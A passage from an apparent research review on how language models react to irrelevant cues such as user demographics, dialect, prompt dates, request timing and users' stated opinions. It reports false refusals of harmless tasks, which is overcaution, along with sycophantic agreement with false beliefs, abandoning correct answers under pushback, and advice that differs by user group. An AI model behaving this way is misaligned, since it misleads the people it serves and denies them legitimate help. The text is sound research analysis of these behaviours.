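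For each question, the researchers tested whether the model's answers differed significantly between groups of users. Llama 3 responded differently after conversations with Black users than after those with White users on a little under half of the medical questions. The researchers then checked whether the differences ran in a consistent direction across all the questions in a set. Both models were more likely to advise users from most non-White groups to seek medical attention than they were to advise White users to, and less likely to give older users this advice. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, and both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

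The share of affected questions makes the effect seem larger than the gaps do, for two reasons. With thousands of conversations per question, even a slight shift in the probability of "yes" can be statistically significant. And for medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence matters most. This selection is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it can't show how often one would occur in everyday use.

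The two models' biases for the various groups correlated at 0.68 in medicine and 0.81 on political facts, but at −0.52 in law, where groups that got more favourable answers from one model tended to get less favourable ones from the other.

A whole conversation is also a much less precise cue than a changed word. The statistical model adjusted for the type of conversation and for some other traits of the user, but two people's conversations also differ in topic, length and style. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and the researchers did not check for this.

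### Different cues for the same group

If a model treated Black users in a particular way, a typical name, a dialect and an explicit label should all bring out that treatment. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts on health, salary and legal advice, many built from the questions by Kearney and colleagues. They gave each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with one of four cues:

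- a first name strongly associated with a race and gender
- a translation of the question into African American Vernacular English
- an earlier conversation with a user from the group
- a label such as "User is a Black male"

The researchers measured how far each cue shifted the answer to every question from the answer given without a cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same. For the same group, shifts from different kinds of cue correlated at only about 0.66. The kind of cue therefore mattered more than the group it was meant to signal.

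Conclusions about bias therefore depended on the cue. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed better outcomes for Black users and another showed worse, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit using a single cue would have found the opposite direction of bias from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. Many of the differences were small, though. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced ratios close to 1, and with this many prompts the confidence intervals can be narrow enough to make even a slight reversal statistically significant.

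One reason for the disagreement is that some cues hardly signal race to the model at all. When the researchers asked the models to infer the user's race from prompts with a Black cue, the share of correct inferences was:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
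| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The last row makes it doubtful that recognising race explains the differences after real conversations, although a model's stated guess is an imperfect measure of what it has detected. The wording may affect the answers directly. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers to prompts in dialect differed more than any other model's. Reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, while the race the cue was meant to signal did not significantly predict them in any.

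Topic is another candidate. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) builds on the observation that people from different groups tend to talk to assistants about different things. Tonneau and colleagues report that it found topic was an important predictor of the advice that follows a conversation. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements, and real and generated conversations, with several phrasings of each name and statement. According to Tonneau and colleagues, it also shows that the choice of cue changes the conclusions, and it covers more models, tasks and attributes.

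In preference learning, the claim that "the model treats Black users differently" is often too broad. A model might have learned to respond to a dialect's grammar without linking it to race. People who write in that dialect would still get different answers, but because of their wording, so a test that varied only users' names would miss the effect.

### How much wording matters on its own

Fluency is itself a cue. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of skill, for example with correct spelling but poor organisation. They sampled 5,000 of the translations, gave them to 34 open-weight models, and had another language model rate the answers from 1 to 5.

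When one aspect of a prompt's fluency was one point higher on a four-point scale, the answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. By comparison, answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. But requests with poorer organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same respects, which is a disadvantage for people who use an assistant to make up for limited English.

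Lost information may explain part of this effect. The "content" aspect measures how well a text develops its ideas, so a low score can mean the request left out details the answer needed. People who checked 100 translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. Among requests with similar meanings, better vocabulary and spelling still went with better answers, while better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The rating model's scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.55), so small differences between aspects deserve little weight.

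None of these prompts identifies the asker, so their effect is part of the baseline that an identity effect must exceed. Yang and colleagues applied their paraphrase comparison to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that language models were sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 patient descriptions. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations and "really". Each model judged whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed further resources such as lab tests.

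Only 5 of 120 statistical tests were significant when the comparison was a paraphrase that changed the same share of the text. All five involved colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models, which changed its answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often after colourful language than after a paraphrase. Changes of gender had no significant effect. Colourful language also had significant effects on the larger model when the comparison was a fixed, irrelevant sentence added to the prompt, but adding that sentence changes much less text than colourful language does, which makes the style look more influential.

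Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions, such as whether to approve an application, in which the person's age, race or gender varies. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable decision by as much as 1.00, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. However, none of the 14 demographic contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase. With so few scenarios, this could mean either that identity has no special effect or that the test was too weak to separate it from the model's large reaction to rewording. The method can detect strong effects, since swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's when the question was whether the patient was male.

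Most of these tests vary the identity of a patient or applicant described in the text. An assistant could ignore a patient's gender in a case description and still react to the gender of the person typing, so the results are more useful as a warning about method than as a measure of how assistants treat the people asking.

### Have persona effects been overestimated?

In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues measured false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task, across 16 open-weight models, 15 personas, three tasks and nine phrasings of the prompt. Testing every combination would have taken too many runs, so they sampled combinations at random and estimated how much each factor contributed to false refusals. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and then the phrasing.

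Refusals on the task of rating offensive language ranged from 87.4% for Llama 2 13B to zero for Qwen2.5 32B. Many newer models almost never refused, so a persona had little to affect. An older study that used Llama 2 could therefore have found a large persona effect that these newer models don't have. But Gemma 2 9B, which is also newer than Llama 2, refused the same task 13 percentage points more often with a persona than without one.

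Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for "a Black person", 12.3% for "a White person" and 4.2% for "an able-bodied person" across models and tasks. Mentioning race at all seems to account for most of the gap between the Black and able-bodied personas, since the Black and White personas differ by only 2.4 points.

The low rank of phrasing can hide large effects on individual models. Three of the nine prompts left the form of the answer open, while the others asked for a bare label. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the open prompts but only 13.2% of all prompts. Since about a third of the prompts were open, they account for nearly all of its refusals. Llama 2 13B refused open prompts less often than the others, at 74.3% compared with 87.4% overall. These opposite effects partly cancel when an analysis pools the models, so answer format can matter a great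 deal to one model and still rank last across 16.

The study also doesn't test the effect of who is asking. Its prompts have the model predict how "a Black person" would classify a text, so the persona is a viewpoint rather than the user's identity. A model might refuse to speak for a group and still treat users from that group like anyone else. A model that rarely refuses could still give users from different groups answers that differ in accuracy or advice.

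The argument that experiments overestimate the effect of these cues is strongest for subtle ones, such as names and earlier conversations. These have produced small average gaps, and few experiments have compared them with paraphrases of matched length. The argument is weakest for explicit self-descriptions that clash with the question, where some models lost a quarter or more of their accuracy, though the largest losses come from older models. Models can also respond to signs that they are being tested, and a biography followed by an exam question looks little like an ordinary request.

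### What finished assistants can't reveal about training

None of these experiments shows that preference training caused the dependence. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways it could have. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions, so that a model learns to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Training might also reward a model for declining to answer when its answer could mislead someone. Both are plausible, but the researchers tested only finished models and had no access to the ratings.

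Training before preference learning could produce some of the same behaviour. A base model continues a text in the same style, so the broken English in Claude's replies to Alexei might be left over from pretraining. Akpinar and colleagues found 35 cases in which a model took on the asker's identity, such as one that answered as an orthodontist and claimed to know too little geography to name a river. They suggest that this may come from the many prompts that assign the model a role. Such prompts could have appeared at any stage of training.

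Comparing model generations also can't isolate the effect of preference training. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was steadier than Sonnet 3, but the two differ in other ways too.

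## Experiments that change only the date or the time

Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's message. For most questions, the date shouldn't affect the answer. It is easier to isolate than the asker's identity, because researchers can replace "May" with "December" and leave the rest of the text intact. Some researchers change the date in the prompt, which tests the model. Others send the same prompt at different times, which tests the whole service, including the computers that run the model.

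### The "winter break" claim

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that it had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to do the work themselves. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. According to Science Times (2023), one user suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

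Rob Lynch, a developer, tested whether the month changes the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to a single coding task. His system prompt gave the month as either May or December, and he collected 477 answers for each. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%, according to his post, which Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. By a t-test, random variation alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 4 million tries.

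Other people couldn't reproduce the result. The AI researcher Ian Arawjo found no effect in a sample of 240 and argued that a t-test was invalid because answer lengths were not normally distributed. That objection is weak, since averages of 477 answers are close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not. His failure to reproduce the effect is better evidence against it. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters in answer length. If the difference of 212 characters were real and stable, 240 answers per month would have detected it about 95% of the time, and 240 answers in total about 75%.

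Even a successful replication would have shown only that one prompt gets shorter answers under one of two dates. Repeating the prompt 477 times reduces sampling noise but doesn't show whether other prompts behave the same way. Lynch also didn't compare May with another month such as June, so any change of month might have shifted the length as much. Matei Zaharia, the chief technology officer of Databricks, told the trade publication CIO Dive that the training text from December may have been less detailed, though he thought the difference was small enough to be chance. An effect of the training text would come from the base model, not from people's preferences.

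### Every date of 2024

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with every date of 2024 in the prompt, changing nothing else. They used six datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions (MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge), mathematics problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval) and translation. They had a language model check that none of the items depended on the current date.

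| Test | Gap between best and worst date, average of nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| GPQA | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| GSM8K | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| HumanEval | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The researchers read the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions from the probability of a single letter. In mathematics, the model writes out a solution, so a small change in an early word can lead to different reasoning and a different result. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step on MMLU, its accuracy also varied more with the date.

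The gap between the best and worst date overstates the effect of a typical change of date, because it grows with the number of dates tried. If scores vary at random and follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two dates, 2.7 for a week and 5.9 for a year. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU had a gap of 2.1 points but a standard deviation of about 0.5, so two dates picked at random would differ by about 0.6 points on average.

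Small tests widen the gap further. GPQA has 198 questions, so a gap of 6 points is 12 questions. In mathematics, the gaps for eight of the nine models are exact multiples of 1/132, which suggests that the researchers used about 132 problems from a dataset of 1,319. The gap of 14 points would then be about 19 problems.

If a model had learned something general about dates, its scores on different tests should rise or fall on the same dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model's scores on pairs of multiple-choice datasets. Both scores were on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing two models on the same dataset also gave 51%. Within single combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between accuracy and the time of year ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. The strongest of these trends are probably too large to be due to chance, but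 the median correlation was 0.02 and the trends had no common direction.

Changing the date also affected accuracy about as much as other small changes to the prompt. The standard deviation of Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 0.78% of its average across dates, 0.78% across six wordings of the system prompt, and 0.75% across different orders of the answer options. The answers that changed with the date were mostly low-confidence ones, with an average probability of 42%, compared with 84% for the answers that stayed the same. When two options have nearly equal probabilities, almost any edit to the prompt can change which one the model picks.

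These results are evidence against a general effect of dates on accuracy. They provide little evidence about style, because a model that had learned to write shorter responses in December could still choose the same answers on a multiple-choice test.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which receives the date from OpenAI's servers, over one week in December 2025. Its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points between days, while repeated runs on the same date gave identical scores. The actual day changed along with the date in the prompt, so day-to-day changes in OpenAI's service could also have contributed.

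### Answers that change while the score stays the same

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six open models on four benchmarks and counted how many items switched between right and wrong. Changing from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of items, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points because gains and losses largely cancelled. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3% of items. Changing the batch size (the number of requests processed together) while keeping the date fixed switched 4.2%. Batch size carries no meaning that a model could have learned to respond to, so a learned response to dates isn't needed to explain the similar effect of a one-day change.

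Zahran and colleagues found that January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output probabilities five times as much as its median date did, and December dates about twice as much. This may not be a winter effect, because they measured the shifts from a baseline date in July, and January is the month farthest from July. The model's system prompt also gives December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, so dates near that month may matter for that reason. Separating these two explanations would take a second baseline date. The measure also doesn't show whether answers got better or worse, and no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly lowered any model's accuracy relative to the baseline.

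### The same prompt at different hours

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one version of GPT-4o the same prompt ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, for a total of 6,930 queries. The prompt was a physics task that lists four statements about batteries and light bulbs, only one of which is correct. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it correctly selected or left out, and its average score was 0.632.

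Tschisgale and Wulff averaged each group of ten scores and looked for cycles with Fourier analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths. Six waves stood out, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, and together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the averaged series. There was no peak at 24 hours. They attribute its absence to a daily rhythm that changes over the week. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces waves with 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 cycles per day, which have periods of 21 and 28 hours. The nearest observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

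The prompt never changed, so a learned response to its wording can't explain such cycles. A hidden date inserted by the provider would have changed only once a day, so it couldn't explain differences between morning and evening. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as an explanation. When demand is high, a provider may save computing power by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model, which could lower the quality of the answers.

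Demand does follow daily and weekly cycles. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that requests to hosted models are lowest around 6 to 8 in the morning and peak around 3 to 4 in the afternoon, and *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports a recurring weekly pattern. These figures don't show that answers get worse at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff propose repeating the test on a local computer with no other users, where cycles caused by load should weaken or disappear.

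The cycles may also be noise. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068, even if the model's performance never changed. The reported peaks imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves almost nothing for real changes over time. The significance test checked about 88 frequencies separately, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four would be expected to appear significant by chance, and six did. Since the 20.3% adds up only the significant frequencies, pure noise could also produce a sizeable figure. Tschisgale and Wulff conclude that the patterns are more than statistical artifacts, but their figures don't rule out noise.

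### Dates that change what the question means

Sometimes a date affects the answer by changing what the user seems to be asking. In informal tests, GPT-4.1 answered "Adolf Hitler" to the question "Who ruled Germany on the 7th of December?" Most people would assume that the question was about last December. When asked whether Germany's rulers on that day were Nazis, the model gave "yes" a probability of nearly 100%, compared with only 20% for the 12th of December. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the model may have interpreted the question as being about 1941, or it may just associate the date with the war. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave "yes" a probability of about 50% for both days. If the question included the year, any remaining difference between the dates couldn't come from uncertainty about which year the user meant.

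A strange date in the system prompt can also change how a model responds to a request. Zahran and colleagues searched about 3.7 million date strings for those that changed the output most. One date in 1941 lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on MMLU by 18.8 points. The most damaging dates mostly made the Llama models refuse, and some refusals included doubts about the date. When the researchers changed the model's stated knowledge cutoff from 2023 to 1900, so that the 1941 date came after it, the accuracy loss disappeared.

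This suggests that the model was responding to an apparent contradiction in its prompt. Another result fits that explanation less well. The date 17 January 3846 lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 36.5 points, while 14 July 3846 did not lower it, even though both dates are equally implausible.

### Dates attached to documents

Dates have a much larger effect when they accompany the documents that a model consults. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a particular day. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The older version lists the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one lists the Boston Bruins. Each version has a revision time, which shows that the newer one was current on that day. Each also has a collection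 date, the day someone downloaded the copy, which is irrelevant to the answer.

The researchers gave one copy of each page the collection date 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates. Across 595 pages, five open models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older copy had the date in the question. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In most cases where a model lost the correct answer, it gave the outdated one instead. Telling the models not to select by collection time hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages. The losses were much smaller when both collection dates were months after the date in the question.

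Both versions of the prompt contain the same texts and dates, so the swap is a well-controlled comparison. Ordinary sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain so large a shift towards the outdated answer. The models seem to match the date in the question with the nearest date attached to a text, even though the revision times are enough to answer correctly. They could have learned to do this from dated web pages or during post-training, but the study tested only finished models, so its results don't show which.

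GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the 128 pages, which is not clear evidence of a real loss. Both reason before they answer, which may help. Letting Qwen3.5 reason first reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points.

### Four explanations and a test for learned dependence

Date effects have at least four possible explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where it fits best |
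|---|---|---|
| Noise | Other trivial edits, or repeated sampling, produce changes of the same size with no consistent direction | Accuracy under ordinary dates, and probably much of the GPT-4o series |
| Infrastructure | Answers change with the time of the request even if the prompt is fixed, but not on a local computer with fixed settings | Possibly the GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 results |
| Inference about the asker's intent | The effect depends on what the date implies and shrinks when the user states what they mean | The 7 December answers, and perhaps some refusals under strange dates |
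| Learned dependence | The date shifts answers in a consistent direction even when it is clearly irrelevant | The swapped collection dates, with the stage of training unknown |

The winter break result could be noise or a dependence learned from web text, and testing one prompt can't show which. None of these experiments shows that a model learned from people's preferences to respond to dates. Zahran and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical examples under different dates and detected no difference in behaviour. But each model's training data had only one date, so it contained no link between the date and a kind of answer.

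An experiment on preference training would have to link the date to a feature of the answer, such as its length. Researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of equally good answers, one short and one long, to questions that have nothing to do with the date. Put a random date in each prompt.
2. Make three copies of the data. In the December copy, the short answer wins 90% of the time under December dates and 50% of the time otherwise. The May copy does the same for May. In the control copy, the short answer wins equally often overall, but the date makes no difference.
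3. Train the same starting model on each copy, with several random seeds, on local computers with a fixed batch size.
4. Before and after training, have the models answer new questions under December, May and other dates, including some dates that the training data left out.

If preference training creates the dependence, the December model should write shorter answers in December and the May model in May. Noise wouldn't follow the planted month across seeds, and the fixed local setup rules out server load as a cause. If the starting model already inferred something from the word "December", the effect should also appear before training and in the control model. With answers as variable as Lynch's, asking 500 questions under each of two dates would measure the difference in length to within about 80 characters.

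This would show that preference training can teach a model to depend on the date. To find out whether ordinary preference data teaches this dependence, researchers could add the real rating dates to the prompts, then train one model on that data and another on the same data with the dates shuffled among the pairs. They would have to shuffle within each topic, because people ask about different things in December than in other months, and a full shuffle would break the link between date and topic as well as the link between date and choice.

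## Comparisons across training stages

To find out when a model began to respond to a cue, researchers give the same questions to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on sample answers) and the model after preference training. Demir and colleagues tracked demographic differences in a similar way, but most such comparisons are about sycophancy, where the cue is the user's stated opinion or the standing of the person who holds it.

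In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, even after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. Many researchers concluded that preference training causes sycophancy, despite the earlier finding about pretrained models.

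*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews further conflicting results. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and training on instructions increased it. That same year, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

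### From biased comparisons to a more agreeable policy

Even if people prefer agreement, a policy trained on their choices won't necessarily agree more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which it does. One of their prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and the user adds that they think it can. Some possible answers agree with this false belief and others correct it. The argument has four steps:

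1. People compare answers. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer show how much agreement is worth to them. For each such pair, take the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer, and call the average B.
2. The reward model learns from these choices. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones by B on average.
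3. The policy trains on the scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting copy. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β). As in the DPO formula, a small β lets the policy move far from the copy.
4. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before this training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ the same average among correcting ones. The share afterwards is

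p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. When β is large, the policy moves only a little, and this condition reduces to agreeing answers having the higher average score.

Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. People then choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. After training, the policy agrees 29% of the time with β at 1 and 65% of the time with β at 0.25, so a modest bias in the comparisons can produce a strong bias in the policy. In this idealised account, preference training amplifies a tendency that the starting policy already has. If the starting policy never agreed, the formula would leave its share of agreeing answers at zero.

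A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to produce the bias. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth gives dangerous advice and wins only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds are −0.09, however, so they score slightly lower than corrections on average. Rare answers matter even more when a low β lets the policy move far. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 5, agreement rises when β is 10 but falls when β is 1, because the policy then shifts heavily toward the few excellent corrections.

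The bias can favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue, so a dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users could still teach the model to agree with each group.

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause makes reward models more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions, as the users of the medical assistant do, but they didn't test this.

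### Testing the amplification, and a proposed correction

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

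The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. An answer that supports the user can be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. The 30–40% therefore measures a preference for agreement combined with any differences in style, length and sentiment.

They then had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected one more likely to agree on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and more likely to contain a correction on the others. Part of this result follows from the setup, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, although the answers came from a different model than the one used for the sorting. The SFT model also became more sycophantic after RLHF. Since the comparison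 starts after SFT, it can't show how sycophantic the base model was.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the example with a constant gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting one, this correction gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. They also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts, which is easier to use in training. Either version needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The correction also doesn't remove any sycophancy from before preference training. The researchers didn't train a model with it.

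### Gap, push and flip

The usual measure of sycophancy is how often a model changes a correct answer to the one the user suggests. Yao and colleagues argue that this flip rate combines two things, how far the suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure these separately:

- The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer, before anyone suggests it.
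- The push is how much the suggestion reduces the gap.
- A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the model's answer, which requires a push at least as large as the gap.

Flip rates, which measure how often a user's suggestion changes a model's answer, can mislead when comparing training stages because they also depend on how strongly the model favored its original answer. For example, a base model might give the correct answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of log(60/20), or 1.1. A suggestion that shifts the gap by 2 toward the wrong answer flips the model's choice. After post-training, the probabilities might be 95% and 1%, a gap of 4.6, so the answer stays the same even if the same suggestion now shifts the gap by 3. Judged by flip rate, the model has become more resistant, although the suggestion moved it further. The larger gap also makes it harder for a user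 to correct the model when it is wrong.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they could test the stages between the base model and the released model. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and placed one of 40 sentences before each question, such as "I think the answer is B" or a report of what a professor or a stranger had said. They directly read the probability the model assigned to each answer letter.

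Post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice about 2 to 20 times larger, depending on the model and dataset, while accuracy changed much less. Within a checkpoint, the lead was several times larger for firmly held answers than for loosely held ones, while the push from a cue differed by at most a factor of two or three, so flip rates mostly reflected the size of the lead.

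### What base models already do

The base models already responded to who made a claim. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's statement affects the model more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and checked them in five model lineages and four datasets. The direction was the same in the base and released models in 196 of the 200 cases. These cases cover only the comparisons the researchers chose to discuss, and post-training did change the ranking of some sentences with similar effects.

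Post-training also widened the differences between sentences in three of the lineages. In the base models, the strongest and weakest sentences were only one or two logits apart (logits are the log-odds scale used for the gap and push). They were several times further apart in the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, while the spread in the Llama 3.1 lineage stayed close to that of its base model.

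Part of the effect doesn't depend on the source's credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" serves as a measure of baseline sensitivity because it doesn't endorse B, but it still had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion moved the answer about one logit more than this bare mention did. A claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as the bare mention, so these models gave extra weight to a good source but didn't discount a bad one below the baseline. After post-training, models did discount the stranger's claim, by a small amount in the main group and by up to about 4 logits in Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

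Giving more weight to a professor's view is reasonable, so the ranking isn't spurious in itself. It becomes a problem when the model abandons a well-supported answer because someone sounds authoritative. Testing for that would require knowing how much weight the professor's view deserves on each question.

### Giving up an answer in conversation

Yao and colleagues also sent each model a second message after it had answered. When the message was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The researchers sorted each model's correct answers into five equal groups by firmness. They excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter. The other base models abandoned at most 20% of the answers in each group, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm groups.

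The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. The behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT version abandoned the most answers and DPO reduced the rate, but in OLMo 2 the rate increased at every stage. Training on preference pairs after SFT can therefore raise or lower the rate.

An objection that names another answer has a stronger effect. "I think the answer is B" flipped 12–52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the first answer, and 61–100% when it came as a reply to that answer. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base, but Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers. Base models were less consistent, since Llama 3.1's changed its answer about half the time, however firm the answer was. The claim that base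 models don't change their answers therefore applies best to objections that don't name an alternative.

### Why other studies find something else

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured nearly the same two quantities in 56 models and reached a similar result for single messages. On identical questions, suggestions flipped 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of the instruction-tuned models' answers. Most of the improvement came from the instruction-tuned models' stronger initial preference for the truth. Suggestions did not shift their preferences detectably less, relative to how widely each model's preferences varied. The benefit also depended on model size. The instruction-tuned model was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

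Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, report the opposite. They tested seven kinds of cue, including suggested answers and misleading examples, on five pairs of models. Llama 3.1's base model flipped its answer on 11 questions and its instruction-tuned version on about 5,950. The base model had only about a quarter as many usable cases, but the rates still differ greatly, at 0.3% and 47%. Only Qwen2.5 had a higher rate in its base model.

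The shortage of usable cases suggests that some base models may tend to repeat one letter whatever they read, which would make them look resistant to every cue. This could explain much of the disagreement, though nobody has tested it directly. Yao and colleagues found that the Llama base model answered 64% of MMLU questions correctly and the instruction-tuned one 67%, so knowledge alone can't account for the shortage. A case counted only if the model answered correctly without the cue, then gave either the correct answer or the cue's answer with it. Gupta and colleagues took the most likely of 16 letters as the model's answer, including letters that weren't among the options, and they note that base models rarely gave a readable answer after a misleading argument.

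Their results also place the change before preference training. In OLMo 2, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The base models' internal activity did contain a clear trace of an explicit suggestion, but not of most other cues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a related finding from OLMo 3. A pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy, extracted from an early pretraining checkpoint at 420 billion words or word fragments, made the released model more sycophantic when applied to it. Patterns from the checkpoints just before and after had no statistically significant effect, and a base model can contain a sycophancy-related pattern without acting on it.

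For conversations, the sharpest disagreement comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models on three benchmarks. These measure how often a model abandons a correct answer, how often it adopts the user's opinion, and how far it validates users who ask for advice.

| Behaviour | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
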